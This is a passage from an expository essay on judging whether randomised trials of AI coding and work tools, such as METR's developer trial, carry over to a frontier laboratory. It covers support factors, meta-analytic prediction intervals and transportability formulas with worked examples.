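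Structured speculation makes experimenters accountable for their extrapolations, though it doesn't make those extrapolations rigorous. It also uses what they learned from running the trial, much of which never appears in the results. Having to predict in advance affects the design too, because an experimenter who expects a difference between cities and villages has a reason to include both. Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg therefore accept most of Deaton and Cartwright's premise but reject the idea that researchers should say nothing until they can fully justify an extrapolation. Chassang and Kapon, in *Designing Randomized Controlled Trials with External Validity in Mind*, add that learning continues after a study ends, so a series of trials can achieve what one trial cannot. One practical obstacle they note is that the work most useful to later researchers often brings little benefit to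 whoever does it.

The economist John List concentrates on what experimenters should report. In a 2020 paper, List proposed that every study cover four topics:

- **Selection:** how the participants came to be in the study, and how they compare with the target population
- **Attrition:** who dropped out or failed to comply, and why
- **Naturalness:** how closely the task, the setting and the time available resemble ordinary life
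- **Scaling:** what would change if many more people received the treatment

In *The Voltage Effect* (2022), List gives related reasons why promising programmes disappoint when they expand. The original result may have been a false positive, or the first participants may have been unusual. The programme may have relied on something scarce, such as exceptionally talented staff. It may also have side effects on other people, or cost too much to run at a larger scale. List recommends testing a programme from the beginning under the conditions it will face later, with ordinary staff and a realistic budget.

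List accepts that results often fail to carry over, but treats the causes as something researchers can investigate one at a time. That makes the problem more manageable than Deaton and Cartwright suggest. Still, a checklist covers only the causes that someone thought to include. Allcott knew a good deal about the households at the early sites and still could not predict the effects at the later ones.

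### What a speedup in coding needs

Even on Deaton and Cartwright's strict view, the trial of 16 developers is useful without extrapolation, because a single trial can refute a general claim. This one is evidence against the belief that skilled programmers always save time with good AI tools. But a forecast about a frontier laboratory, a company that builds the most capable AI models, also requires the further argument about support factors.

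The table lists factors that a coding speedup plausibly needs. Several come from METR's analysis of its own trial. The entries for the laboratory are judgements about how such companies work, not measurements.

| Support factor | Developers in the 2025 trial | Frontier laboratory in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model that can do most of the task | Partly, since its output often needed major changes | Yes for much engineering work, with access to the newest models |
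| A quick way to check the output | Partly, since tests existed but human reviewers had high standards | Yes for code with tests or experiments with a numerical score, no for choosing research directions |
| Tolerance for rough code | No | Yes for one-off experiments, no for the systems that run large training jobs |
| Written knowledge of the project | Often missing | Varies by team, but the company can write it down or build tools that supply it |
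| Practice with the tools | Limited for many | Yes |
| Work that people do slowly without AI | Rarely, since they knew their projects well | Mixed, since staff are experts on their own systems but often try new things |
| Room for more output in later stages | Not needed, since the measured time excluded waiting for reviewers | Often no, since reviewers and computing power are limited |

For engineering work, a laboratory has most of what the 16 developers lacked, so their slowdown is weak evidence that AI slows a laboratory's engineers, even before accounting for improvements in the tools. Expertise is the factor most likely to apply in a laboratory too, because someone who can make a change quickly by hand has less to gain from AI in either place. A large speedup in engineering would not justify expecting one in research judgement, because the laboratory lacks a quick way to check the output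 of that work.

The last row resembles the cocoa example. One developer who works faster barely adds to anyone else's queue. If everyone at a company writes code several times faster, they all compete for the same reviewers and computers, and each person's gain may shrink. Randomly assigning individual tasks to AI, as METR did, would miss most of this effect because the queues would delay tasks in both groups.

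A forecaster also faces the choice that Pritchett and Sandefur describe, in this case between a rigorous speed ratio of 0.84 from different people using older tools and laboratory staff's own reports of their productivity. Those reports are relevant but probably biased. The trial can help correct for that bias, because its developers believed their speed ratio was 1.25 when it was 0.84, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If laboratory staff reported working four times as fast and overestimated their speed by the same factor, their true speed ratio would be about 2.7.

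That correction assumes the bias is the same in both places, and it might not be. Laboratory staff have more practice with AI, which could make them better judges of it, but they also work for companies that sell it. The correction is still more defensible than applying 0.84 directly to the laboratory, which would require the effects of all the support factors in the table to cancel out.

Structured speculation would make such judgements testable. For example, a forecaster who thinks easy checking is the most important support factor could predict that, within one laboratory, AI's speed ratio will be at least 50% higher on tasks with automatic tests than on tasks that an expert must judge. The laboratory could check this in a few weeks by randomly assigning some of its tasks to be done without AI, if its staff were willing to work that way.

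## How much AI's effect varies, and what that predicts for a new setting

Other experiments show that AI's effect varies a great deal from person to person, so a forecaster has to consider support factors before applying the result of METR's open-source trial to a frontier laboratory. Statisticians have a standard way to use that variation to predict the effect in a setting nobody has studied.

Most of these experiments tested tools from 2022 to 2024, which completed lines of code or drafted text for a person to edit. Their averages are too out of date to use as estimates of what AI does in late 2026, but they still show how much the effects of similar tools can differ between groups of people.

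### Experiments with programmers

The most widely repeated figure comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In May and June 2022, they had 95 freelancers write a simple web server in JavaScript and randomly gave about half of them GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Among those who finished, the Copilot group averaged 71 minutes and the others 161. That is 55.8% less time, or a speed ratio of 2.26. The confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, or a speed ratio of about 1.3 to 9.

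The task suited the tool because twelve automatic tests checked whether the server worked, and nobody had to maintain the code or fit it into an existing project. Faster participants earned more, up to $160 for finishing within half an hour. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

The freelancers who used Copilot estimated that it raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain, whereas METR's developers overestimated theirs. The control group gave the same average estimate after watching a one-minute video about Copilot, so the figure may reflect general expectations more than experience. Still, the freelancers' underestimate is a reason to be careful about correcting everyone's self-reported speedup by the factor of 1.5 from METR's trial.

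Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, chose a task closer to a company's ordinary work. In summer 2024, they asked 96 Google engineers to add a message-logging service to code they had not seen before, starting from ten files and 474 lines. Engineers with Google's AI features switched on took 96 minutes on average, and the others took 114. After adjusting for the engineers' seniority, daily coding hours and use of AI, Paradis and colleagues estimated a time saving of 21%, a speed ratio of 1.27. The confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so it narrowly includes no effect.

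Paradis and colleagues think their estimate is smaller than Peng's mainly because of who took part, since freelancers probably vary more in skill than Google's engineers. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different tasks and tools.

In both of these trials, everyone did the same task. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, instead studied developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments themselves, giving Copilot to some developers before the rest. Across 4,867 developers, those using Copilot completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The study measured completed tasks by counting pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. These counts are only a rough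 measure of speed.

Although this experiment was large, its standard error on a logarithmic scale is about 0.08, the same as in METR's trial of 16 developers. It measured people's weekly output, which varies for many reasons, while METR timed individual tasks and adjusted for how long each developer expected them to take. However, METR's standard error applies only to those 16 people.

Very few randomised trials have tested newer coding tools. Apart from METR's, there is one that Anthropic published in January 2026, described in *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had 52 mostly junior engineers do exercises with Trio, a Python library. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, and scored 17 percentage points lower on an immediate quiz on the material.

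### Experiments with other workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents while their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Access was not randomised, so the study relies on the timing of the rollout. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour. After two months in the job, they performed as well as agents without AI who had more than six months' experience. They also kept some of their gains when the software was down, which suggests they had learned from it.

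Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, tested a similar assistant with proper random assignment in early 2024. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report that it reduced the time agents needed to identify a customer's problem by 8.2% but shortened whole chats by only 1.1%. All 5,940 agents had been in the job for less than a year, so the earlier study would have suggested a large gain.

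Two trials of "AI for customer support" can test quite different things, which explains some of the difference in their results. Alibaba's assistant worked only in the opening stage of a chat, and agents used its suggestions in about a fifth of chats. Identifying the problem took 36 seconds on average, while a chat lasted nearly eight minutes, so even eliminating that stage would have shortened the average chat by less than a tenth.

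*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al.) found effects in opposite directions within a single company. Its experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023. Around half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe in 18 steps. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps, took 25.1% less time to reach the last one and received much higher marks for quality than those without it.

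The remaining consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed this task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong.

| Condition | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and training in how to prompt it | 60% | 26 minutes |

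A trial that measured only time would have counted this as a speedup of up to 44%. Training made the consultants even faster but less likely to get the right answer. Because the researchers chose the task so that GPT-4 would fail at it, the result shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, measured revenues and profits, which are much further from the AI's output. They studied 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya for five months and gave a random subset access to a GPT-4 assistant for business advice. They found no detectable average effect.

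None of these people were doing scientific research. The best-known study that appeared to measure AI's effect on research was a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a PhD student at MIT, about a company with more than 1,000 researchers. The paper claimed that teams with an AI tool had discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. In May 2025, MIT disowned the paper in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), saying it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper had thanked, said they were speaking out partly because it was influencing projections of AI's effect on science. Any forecast that still relies on the paper needs redoing.

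### Who gains the most

Researchers usually look for effect modifiers by comparing AI's effect across groups within their own experiment. They have most often examined experience and skill.

| People and work | Who gained more from AI |
|---|---|
| Freelancers writing a web server | Less experienced programmers, and those who code more hours a day |
| Google engineers adding a service | Possibly senior engineers, and those who code more hours a day |
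| Developers at three companies | Less experienced developers |
| Support agents at a software company | New and less skilled agents, by about 30%, with little gain for the best |
| Support agents at Alibaba | Agents with lower ratings, while the top fifth gave worse service |
| Consultants developing a product | Those in the bottom half on an earlier task |
| Kenyan entrepreneurs | Those whose businesses were already doing well |

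Novices gained more in most of these experiments. In customer support, this is probably because the AI suggests what an experienced agent would have said anyway. Ni and colleagues found that Alibaba's best agents did slightly worse with the tool. They used its suggestions less than other agents did, so they probably weren't relying on it too much. But they spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly, which suggests the tool disrupted a routine that already worked.

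The Kenyan result was the opposite. Otis and colleagues found that entrepreneurs with weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those with stronger businesses may have done over 15% better. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose to follow different parts of it. Skill may make AI more useful when the user has to pick the good suggestions from many.

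This matters for a frontier laboratory because its staff are highly skilled. Trials of ordinary workers will overstate what these staff gain from AI if their work resembles customer support, and understate it if their work resembles running a business. Fixing a known bug seems closer to customer support and choosing which experiment to run closer to running a business, but this is a guess, since nobody has run the comparison on research work.

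The evidence about programmers is weaker than it may look in the table. Programmers in Peng's trial saved about eight minutes less for each extra year of experience, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Paradis and colleagues suggest that senior engineers may gain more, but their test found almost no evidence of a difference (p = 0.71). In both trials, people who coded for more hours a day appeared to gain more, but only Peng's result was statistically significant.

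Michels and colleagues argue that the findings on seniority are compatible because researchers measured different things, such as output, quality and how much people learned. This explains some of the disagreement, for example why junior engineers might finish more tasks while understanding less of their code. Different measures can't explain the weak, conflicting evidence from the trials of freelancers and Google's engineers, because both trials measured time, but chance is an adequate explanation.

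Familiarity with a task affects how much AI helps, separately from general experience, since a very experienced person can still face a new problem. METR's developers were slowed down more on familiar kinds of task. Similarly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the biggest gains on fairly rare problems, which agents had less practice with. Anthropic's trial fits this pattern less well, because it found no clear speedup even with an unfamiliar library. However, its participants were doing exercises to learn the library, where AI may save less time than in ordinary work.

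Michels and colleagues conjecture that the code itself explains much of the disagreement in results for programmers, because AI speeds up work on new code but helps less, or even hurts, on old and complicated code. The trial results roughly follow this order: a large gain on a server written from scratch, a smaller one on an unfamiliar part of Google's code, and a loss on the mature projects in METR's trial. But these trials also differ in the participants, the tools and the standard the code had to meet. No study in the review was designed to test the conjecture. Testing it would take a trial that randomises AI use on both kinds of code with the same developers.

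### From several trials to a new setting

A forecaster can allow for variation without knowing what causes it. Suppose researchers have run trials in several settings. Let y_j be the estimated effect in trial j, expressed as the logarithm of the time ratio. The hierarchical model, also called a random-effects model, treats each estimate as a sum of three parts:

y_j = μ + u_j + e_j

μ is the average true effect across settings. u_j is the between-study deviation, or how far the true effect in setting j is from that average. e_j is sampling error. The model usually gives u_j a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and e_j a normal distribution with standard deviation s_j, the standard error of trial j. Recruiting more people for a trial reduces s_j but has no effect on τ.

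Two different intervals follow from this. If m is the estimate of μ and SE(m) is its standard error, then

95% confidence interval for the average effect = m ± 1.96 × SE(m)

95% prediction interval for the effect in a new setting = m ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE(m)²)

As trials accumulate, SE(m) and the confidence interval shrink towards zero. The prediction interval never becomes narrower than m ± 1.96τ, because the effect in a new setting will still deviate from the average. A forecaster estimating the effect in one laboratory needs the prediction interval, but published summaries often give only the confidence interval.

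The four programming trials with usable standard errors make a rough example. Treating Cui's 26% increase in completed tasks as a 26% increase in speed, and converting everything to the logarithmic scale, gives these inputs:

| Trial | Time ratio | Logarithm (y_j) | Standard error (s_j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, 2022 | 0.44 | −0.82 | 0.39 |
| Developers at three companies | 0.79 | −0.23 | 0.08 |
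| Google engineers, 2024 | 0.79 | −0.24 | 0.14 |
| Open-source developers, early 2025 | 1.19 | +0.17 | 0.08 |

The next step is to estimate τ by checking whether the results differ by more than sampling error would produce. Give each trial a weight w_j = 1/s_j² and let ȳ be the weighted average of the estimates. With k trials, a common method uses

Q = Σ w_j (y_j − ȳ)²

τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / [Σ w_j − (Σ w_j²)/(Σ w_j)]

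If the true effect were the same in all four trials, Q would be around 3. It is about 18.5, which gives a τ of 0.26. Leaving out the freelancer trial, which found an unusually large speedup, only reduces τ to 0.24, so that trial isn't responsible for the variation.

Combining the trials with this τ gives an average time ratio of 0.85, with a confidence interval of 0.63 to 1.14. The prediction interval for a new setting is 0.47 to 1.53, which is a speed ratio of 0.65 to 2.1. Even that is too narrow, because it treats τ as known when it is estimated from only four trials. A standard correction replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 4.3, which widens the prediction interval to 0.23 to 3.1. People using AI in the next setting could therefore work at anywhere from about a third of their normal speed to more than four times it.

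That range is very wide, but nearly all of Cotra's estimate for Anthropic's researchers, 4 to 9 times their old speed, is above it. So if Cotra is right, an unusually favourable setting probably doesn't explain the whole speedup, and tools newer than those of 2022 to early 2025 must account for much of the difference.

The calculation assumes that the new setting resembles a random draw from the kinds of setting researchers have already studied. This assumption failed badly in Allcott's study of energy letters, where the first places to run a trial were unusual. Companies that make AI tools were also involved in three of the four programming trials, and may have chosen tasks or workplaces where the tools do well.

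### How much effects vary in other fields

Four trials are too few to show whether a τ of 0.26 is typical, but development economics has far more studies to compare. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) compiled results from evaluations of aid programmes and found that effects varied a great deal. The collection covered about 600 papers on 20 types of programme, according to Vivalt's *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after Vivalt adjusted for study size.

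In an earlier draft, Vivalt calculated that, for an average combination of programme and outcome, 37% of studies found a statistically significant benefit, 58% found nothing significant and 5% found significant harm. After one study with a significant benefit, the next had a 61% chance of finding nothing significant, so a single success did little to improve the odds. These figures exaggerate how much the true effects vary, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. The hierarchical model avoids this problem by separating u_j from e_j.

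Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, applied it to seven randomised trials of small loans to poor households and attributed about 60% of the variation between the trials to sampling error. The true effects varied moderately, and the average was small and possibly negligible. For the four programming trials, the equivalent share is only about 16%, although the methods differ somewhat. The programming results seem to disagree mainly because AI had different effects on different people and tasks.

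Vivalt's finding of large variation is consistent with Meager's finding of moderate variation, because Meager compared trials of one fairly uniform product, microcredit, while Vivalt covered many types of programme and organisation. The effects of AI tools for programmers are likely to vary more than those of microcredit, because the tools range from autocomplete to agents that edit whole projects.

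Both economists also found that some of the variation is predictable. Vivalt appreciably reduced the unexplained part by accounting for each study's characteristics. Meager found that the loans' economic features predicted differences in their effects better than the evaluation methods did. Households that already had business experience saw larger effects, but those effects also varied more from place to place. If the same is true of skilled AI users, a forecaster could rightly expect a larger benefit for a laboratory's staff while being less certain of its size.

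### What a single trial can predict

METR's early-2025 trial differs from the other three in so many ways that some forecasters will prefer to consider it alone. The hierarchical model then has only one equation:

y_1 = μ + u_1 + e_1

In the trial, y_1 is 0.17 and the standard error for e_1 is about 0.08. We can't tell from this result whether AI slowed programmers down in general (μ) or this setting was unusual (u_1). The data would have contained no information about τ no matter how many tasks METR had timed.

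The forecaster therefore has to get τ from elsewhere. If τ is known and the forecaster starts with no view about μ, the uncertainty about μ has a standard deviation of √(s_1² + τ²). If τ is zero, meaning that AI has the same effect in every setting, the probability that AI slows people down on average is about 98%. It falls to 77% if τ is 0.22, and to 71% if τ is 0.31.

Those two values of τ are typical of medicine and economics. The medical value comes from 276 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of several trials) in the Cochrane database, and the economic value comes from only six meta-analyses covering 33 studies. A full Bayesian calculation starts with a range of plausible values for τ, called a prior, and updates it with METR's result. The table gives the results for priors based on each field, and for a vague prior that allows even sixteenfold speedups and slowdowns.

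| Basis of the prior | Typical τ after adding METR's trial | Probability of a slowdown on average | Average time ratio across settings (95%) | Time ratio in a new setting (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.54 | 66% | 0.34 to 3.5 | 0.13 to 9.6 |
| Economics | 0.30 | 72% | 0.44 to 2.9 | 0.29 to 4.5 |
| Medicine | 0.21 | 79% | 0.63 to 2.3 | 0.42 to 3.3 |

With the economic prior, AI could change the average task time across settings to anywhere from about 0.45 to 2.93 times the usual time. Results in any one new setting could vary more widely, from 0.29 to 4.5 times the usual time. Borrowing information about how large average effects tend to be, as well as how much effects vary, narrows the range for a new setting to 0.42 to 2.8 times with the economic data and 0.50 to 2.4 times with the medical data.

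So the trial alone was compatible with large speedups elsewhere, even if the tools did not improve. This counts against treating the 19% slowdown as a general fact about AI in early 2025. The exact figures are much less reliable than this general conclusion.

The spread comes almost entirely from the prior. METR's trial moved the typical τ only from 0.31 to 0.30 with the prior from economic data, and from 0.22 to 0.21 with the prior from medical data. A prior based on more uniform treatments, such as Opower's letters, would give a much narrower interval from the same trial.

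Medicine and economics may also be poor guides to AI. The medical trials in a meta-analysis typically test similar treatments for the same condition, whereas AI can help with part of a task or do all of it, which probably makes its effects more variable. The units also differ. Many medical trials report odds ratios, and a standard deviation of 0.22 in the logarithm of an odds ratio means something different from 0.22 in the logarithm of task time. The four programming trials gave a τ of 0.26, between the two borrowed values, which is somewhat reassuring but could easily be a coincidence.

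More seriously, the 66% to 79% probability of an average slowdown leaves out every other experiment with AI. In the calculation with all four programming trials, that probability is only about 14%. The higher figure is what someone should believe after seeing only METR's trial, but no forecaster is in that position. Even the lower figure is about the average effect across a vaguely defined set of workplaces, whereas a forecaster needs the effect in a particular laboratory.

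### Variation between developers and tasks

The hierarchical model also works within a single trial, with developers taking the place of studies. METR published data from a second trial, which it ran in late 2025 with newer tools, and the following equation allows each developer in it to have a different effect:

log T_ij = α + a_j + (β + b_j) × AI_ij + δ × log F_ij + ε_ij

This is the regression from METR's first trial with two terms added for each developer j. The term a_j allows some developers to be slower in general relative to their forecasts, and b_j is how far developer j's effect differs from the average effect, β. The model pulls each developer's estimate towards the average, especially if it is based on only a few tasks, so that a lucky week is less likely to be mistaken for skill at using AI.

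Fitting this equation gives an average saving of about 7% of task time. The developer who gained the most saved an estimated 25%, which is a speed ratio of 1.33. That is far below the speedups of four times or more that Anthropic's researchers would need, although a model that pulls estimates towards the average can understate an exceptional developer's gain.

The effect also varied by task. AI saved around 12% of the time on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the others. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the one-hour cut-off was chosen after trying several and favouring those that produced a larger gap. None of these estimates has a confidence interval. But the direction matches METR's first trial, where the slowdown disappeared on the tasks with the largest predicted savings. Surveys may therefore be more useful to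 forecasters for ranking tasks than for measuring the speedup.

These figures cover only the tasks and developers that stayed in the trial, and some developers had held back work they didn't want to do without AI. A crude correction is to assume that half of the relevant work is missing and that AI helped more with it, by the same 7 points that separated the two groups of tasks. Averaging the result for a typical developer with the result for the one who gained the most then gives a saving of roughly 20%, or a speed ratio of 1.25. This estimate deliberately leans towards a large effect, but it still assumes that the missing tasks resemble the most favourable ones in the data. If developers held back the tasks that AI could do in a tenth of the time, the remaining data wouldn't show it.

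## Transportability: correcting for known differences between trial and target

The hierarchical model treats a new workplace as a random draw from the kinds that researchers have studied, but a forecaster often knows how the workplace differs from those studied. If a laboratory's staff spend more time on new code than the developers in a trial did, and AI helps more with new code, the trial's average understates how much AI helps the laboratory. Transportability methods correct for differences like this without an experiment in the target, by combining the effects measured in a trial with data on the target's mix of people and tasks.

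*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) uses "generalizability" when everyone in the target population was eligible for the trial, and "transportability" when some were not. Most staff at a frontier laboratory could not have joined METR's trial of open-source developers, so a forecast about them is a transportability problem.

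### Marking what differs

A causal diagram shows a researcher's assumptions about what affects what. Each variable is a point, with an arrow to each variable it directly affects. In a diagram of AI-assisted programming, task type and AI use each have an arrow to task time. In everyday work, task type also has an arrow to AI use, because developers choose which tasks to do with AI. Random assignment removes that arrow. The diagram doesn't specify the size or shape of any effect, so any variable with an arrow to task time might also change how much AI helps.

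*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) extends these diagrams to two populations. The extended version, called a selection diagram, keeps the arrows that the trial and the target share and adds a square node pointing to each variable whose mechanism might differ between them. A square pointing to the type of task means that the two settings may have different mixes of tasks. A square pointing to task time is more serious, because it means that the same type of task, with the same access to AI, might take a different amount of time in the target for reasons outside the diagram.

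The variables without squares matter just as much, because leaving a square out means assuming that this part of the process works the same way in the trial and the target. If every variable has a square, the two share no known mechanism and the trial provides no information about the target.

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". METR's list of six claims that its trial does not support is a useful list of threats, but it doesn't include the assumptions under which the result would carry over. A forecaster can use a selection diagram to state those assumptions.

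### The transport formula

Suppose a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect at each age, and people in New York are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the effect in New York is the average of the age-specific effects from Los Angeles, weighted by New York's age distribution. In symbols,

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

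Here y is the outcome, z is the stratum (in this case, an age group) and the asterisk marks the target population. The term do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to x, as in a randomised trial, instead of letting people choose it. The first factor on the right comes from the trial and the second from ordinary data about the target, such as a census.

The formula is valid if the strata account for every relevant difference between the populations, meaning that once we know a person's stratum and treatment, knowing their population gives no further information about the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables that meets this condition S-admissible. The treatment must also be unable to change these variables. "Tasks where the developer accepted the AI's code" would not qualify as a stratum, because developers can accept AI code only if they have AI. Pearl and Bareinboim derive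 other formulas for some such cases, but these require data on how the treatment changes the variable in the target.

Whether a variable meets the condition depends on why the populations differ, which the data may not show. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers record language skill instead of age. If New Yorkers' language skills differ because they are older, ignoring the difference gives the wrong answer. If the two populations are the same age but New Yorkers learned the language earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by language skill introduces an error. The recorded data could look identical in both cases.

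Job titles could mislead a forecaster in the same way. Suppose a trial finds that AI helps senior engineers less, and a laboratory has many senior engineers because it promotes people quickly. Its senior engineers may have no more experience than the trial's junior ones, in which case reweighting by title would make the estimate worse.

For more complicated diagrams, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for finding a correct formula whenever one exists. The formula is reliable only if the diagram is accurate, which depends on someone's judgement about where to place the squares.

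### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A trial measures AI's effect on two types of work, and a forecaster wants to estimate its effect at a company that also runs long experiments.

| Type of work | Time ratio with AI | Share of trial | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixes in familiar code | 1.25 | 80% | 30% |
| New code | 0.70 | 20% | 40% |
| Long experiments | Not measured | 0% | 30% |

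The trial's overall time ratio is

0.80 × 1.25 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 1.14

so AI made the work take 14% longer. If r is the unknown time ratio for long experiments, the target's ratio is

0.30 × 1.25 + 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.30 × r = 0.655 + 0.30r

If r is between 0.5 and 1.2, the target's time ratio is between about 0.81 and 1.02, a speed ratio of 0.99 to 1.24. AI saves the company time unless it makes long experiments take at least 15% longer. Although the trial found a slowdown, its data suggest that the target probably gets a speedup with the same tools.

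The shares in the formula must be shares of working time without AI. Out of 100 hours of work without AI, the trial's developers would spend 80 on small fixes and 20 on new code. With AI, the same work would take 100 hours and 14 hours. Small fixes would therefore make up 88% of the hours logged by developers already using AI, and putting that share into the formula would give 1.18 instead of 1.14. Shares of the number of tasks are also wrong if some types of task take longer than others. For the same reason, METR's time ratio of 1.19, which gives every task equal weight, can't simply go into this formula.

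### Adjusting for many differences at once

Post-stratification means calculating the effect in each stratum, then averaging those effects weighted by each stratum's share of the target. Stuart, Cole and colleagues (2010) point out in *The use of propensity scores to assess the generalizability of results* that this becomes infeasible with many variables. Ten yes-or-no features of a task would create 1,024 strata, more than four times the number of tasks in METR's trial.

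Researchers therefore use statistical models, and Dahabreh and colleagues compare three approaches. All three need individual records from the trial and the background characteristics of people in the target, but not those people's outcomes.

In **outcome modelling**, the researcher uses the trial data to fit two models that predict outcomes from people's characteristics, one for those who got the treatment and one for those who did not. The researcher then applies both models to everyone in the target sample and averages the difference between the two predictions.

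**Weighting** makes the trial's participants resemble the target. The researcher estimates p(X), the probability that someone with characteristics X is in the trial rather than the target sample, and gives each participant a weight proportional to

[1 − p(X)] / p(X)

This is the inverse of the odds of being in the trial, so it gives more weight to kinds of participants that are rare in the trial but common in the target. In the worked example, the weight for each type of work is its share in the target divided by its share in the trial. Each hour of new code counts 2 times and each hour of small fixes 0.375 times. Long experiments can't be weighted this way because their share in the trial is zero.

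**Doubly robust estimators** combine the two. They start with the outcome model's predictions for the target, then use the weighted trial data to correct the model's average error. With a large enough sample, the estimate will be right if either the outcome model or the weighting model is right.

Dahabreh and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data. In one scenario, about 200 people from a group of 2,000 joined a trial, and those who would benefit more were more likely to join. The true effect averaged 1 across the whole group, and the unadjusted trial overestimated the effect on non-participants by 0.77. All three approaches removed nearly all of that bias, but the weighting estimates varied much more between simulated trials. Their standard deviation was 1.06 at best, compared with 0.28 for outcome modelling and about 0.4 for the better doubly robust methods. The comparison favours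 outcome modelling because every method was given a correct model, which researchers rarely have.

*Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (Frattini, Torkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar simulation of AI-assisted code review. The simulation assumed that AI helps inexperienced reviewers most and that those reviewers are also the easiest to recruit. Simply comparing the AI and no-AI groups vastly overestimated the average benefit. Weighting and outcome modelling both gave estimates centred near the true value, and outcome modelling was again more precise. But experience was the only effect modifier, and the methods had complete data on it, so the simulation shows only that the methods work when their assumptions hold. Frattini and colleagues knew of no earlier use of these methods in software engineering research.

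### Differences in people, treatment, outcome and context

Reweighting can correct for only some of the differences between a trial and a target. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) divides external validity into populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. The table applies this division to a forecast based on METR's early-2025 trial, counting tasks as part of the population.

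| Difference | METR's trial | Forecast for a frontier laboratory | What could correct for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and tasks | Experienced developers on projects they knew well | Engineers and scientists doing many kinds of work | Reweighting, for the kinds of people and tasks in the trial |
| Treatment | Mostly Cursor with early-2025 models | Much newer AI agents | Evidence about the newer tools |
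| Outcome | Hours per task | Research progress | A model of how saved hours become progress |
| Context | Mature open-source projects | A company whose staff share reviewers and computers | Trials in several contexts, or an assumption about how context matters |

In this scheme, features that vary within the trial are part of the population, and features that are the same for everyone in the trial are part of the context. METR's trial included no small, new projects, so project age is part of its context, and no reweighting of the 246 tasks could show what would have happened on new projects. If a trial included projects of all ages, project age would be a population difference, which reweighting can correct for.

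Egami and Hartman consider differences in treatment and outcome much harder to correct after an experiment, and advise researchers to design both to be as close to the target as possible. When the size of an effect doesn't carry over, they also suggest asking only whether its direction does. That could help someone testing a theory about when AI slows people down, but a forecaster of AI progress needs to know the size of the effect.

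### How the correction fails

Overlap is the requirement that every kind of person or task in the target also occurs in the trial. Long experiments violate it in the worked example because the trial had none, and as Frattini and colleagues note, no statistical method can recover the effect in a stratum that the trial never sampled. An outcome model would still produce an estimate for long experiments, but only by extrapolating from small fixes and new code. Dahabreh and colleagues recommend checking for people in the target who had almost no chance of being in the trial. One remedy is to limit the forecast to the kinds of work that the trial covered, which in the example make up 70% of the target's work and have a combined time ratio of 0.94. But this leaves out long experiments, which may be the company's most important work for AI progress.

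Unmeasured effect modifiers are harder to notice. Suppose the time ratio for small fixes is 1.35 when reviewers are strict and 0.85 when they are lenient, and 80% of the trial's small fixes went to strict reviewers. The average is 1.25, as before. If only 20% of the target's small fixes go to strict reviewers, the target's ratio for small fixes is 0.95, and its overall range falls from 0.81–1.02 to 0.72–0.93. A forecaster without data on review standards couldn't know that the first range was wrong.

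Stuart and colleagues devised a partial check for this problem. They compared 37 Maryland primary schools that had volunteered for a trial of a behaviour programme with the state's other primary schools that were not using the programme. The two groups differed on the characteristics that predicted joining the trial, by more than in 997 of 1,000 random draws of 37 schools. They then weighted the trial's control schools to resemble the rest of the state and compared the control schools' later results with the state's actual results. The two sets of results should have matched if the weights had captured the important differences.

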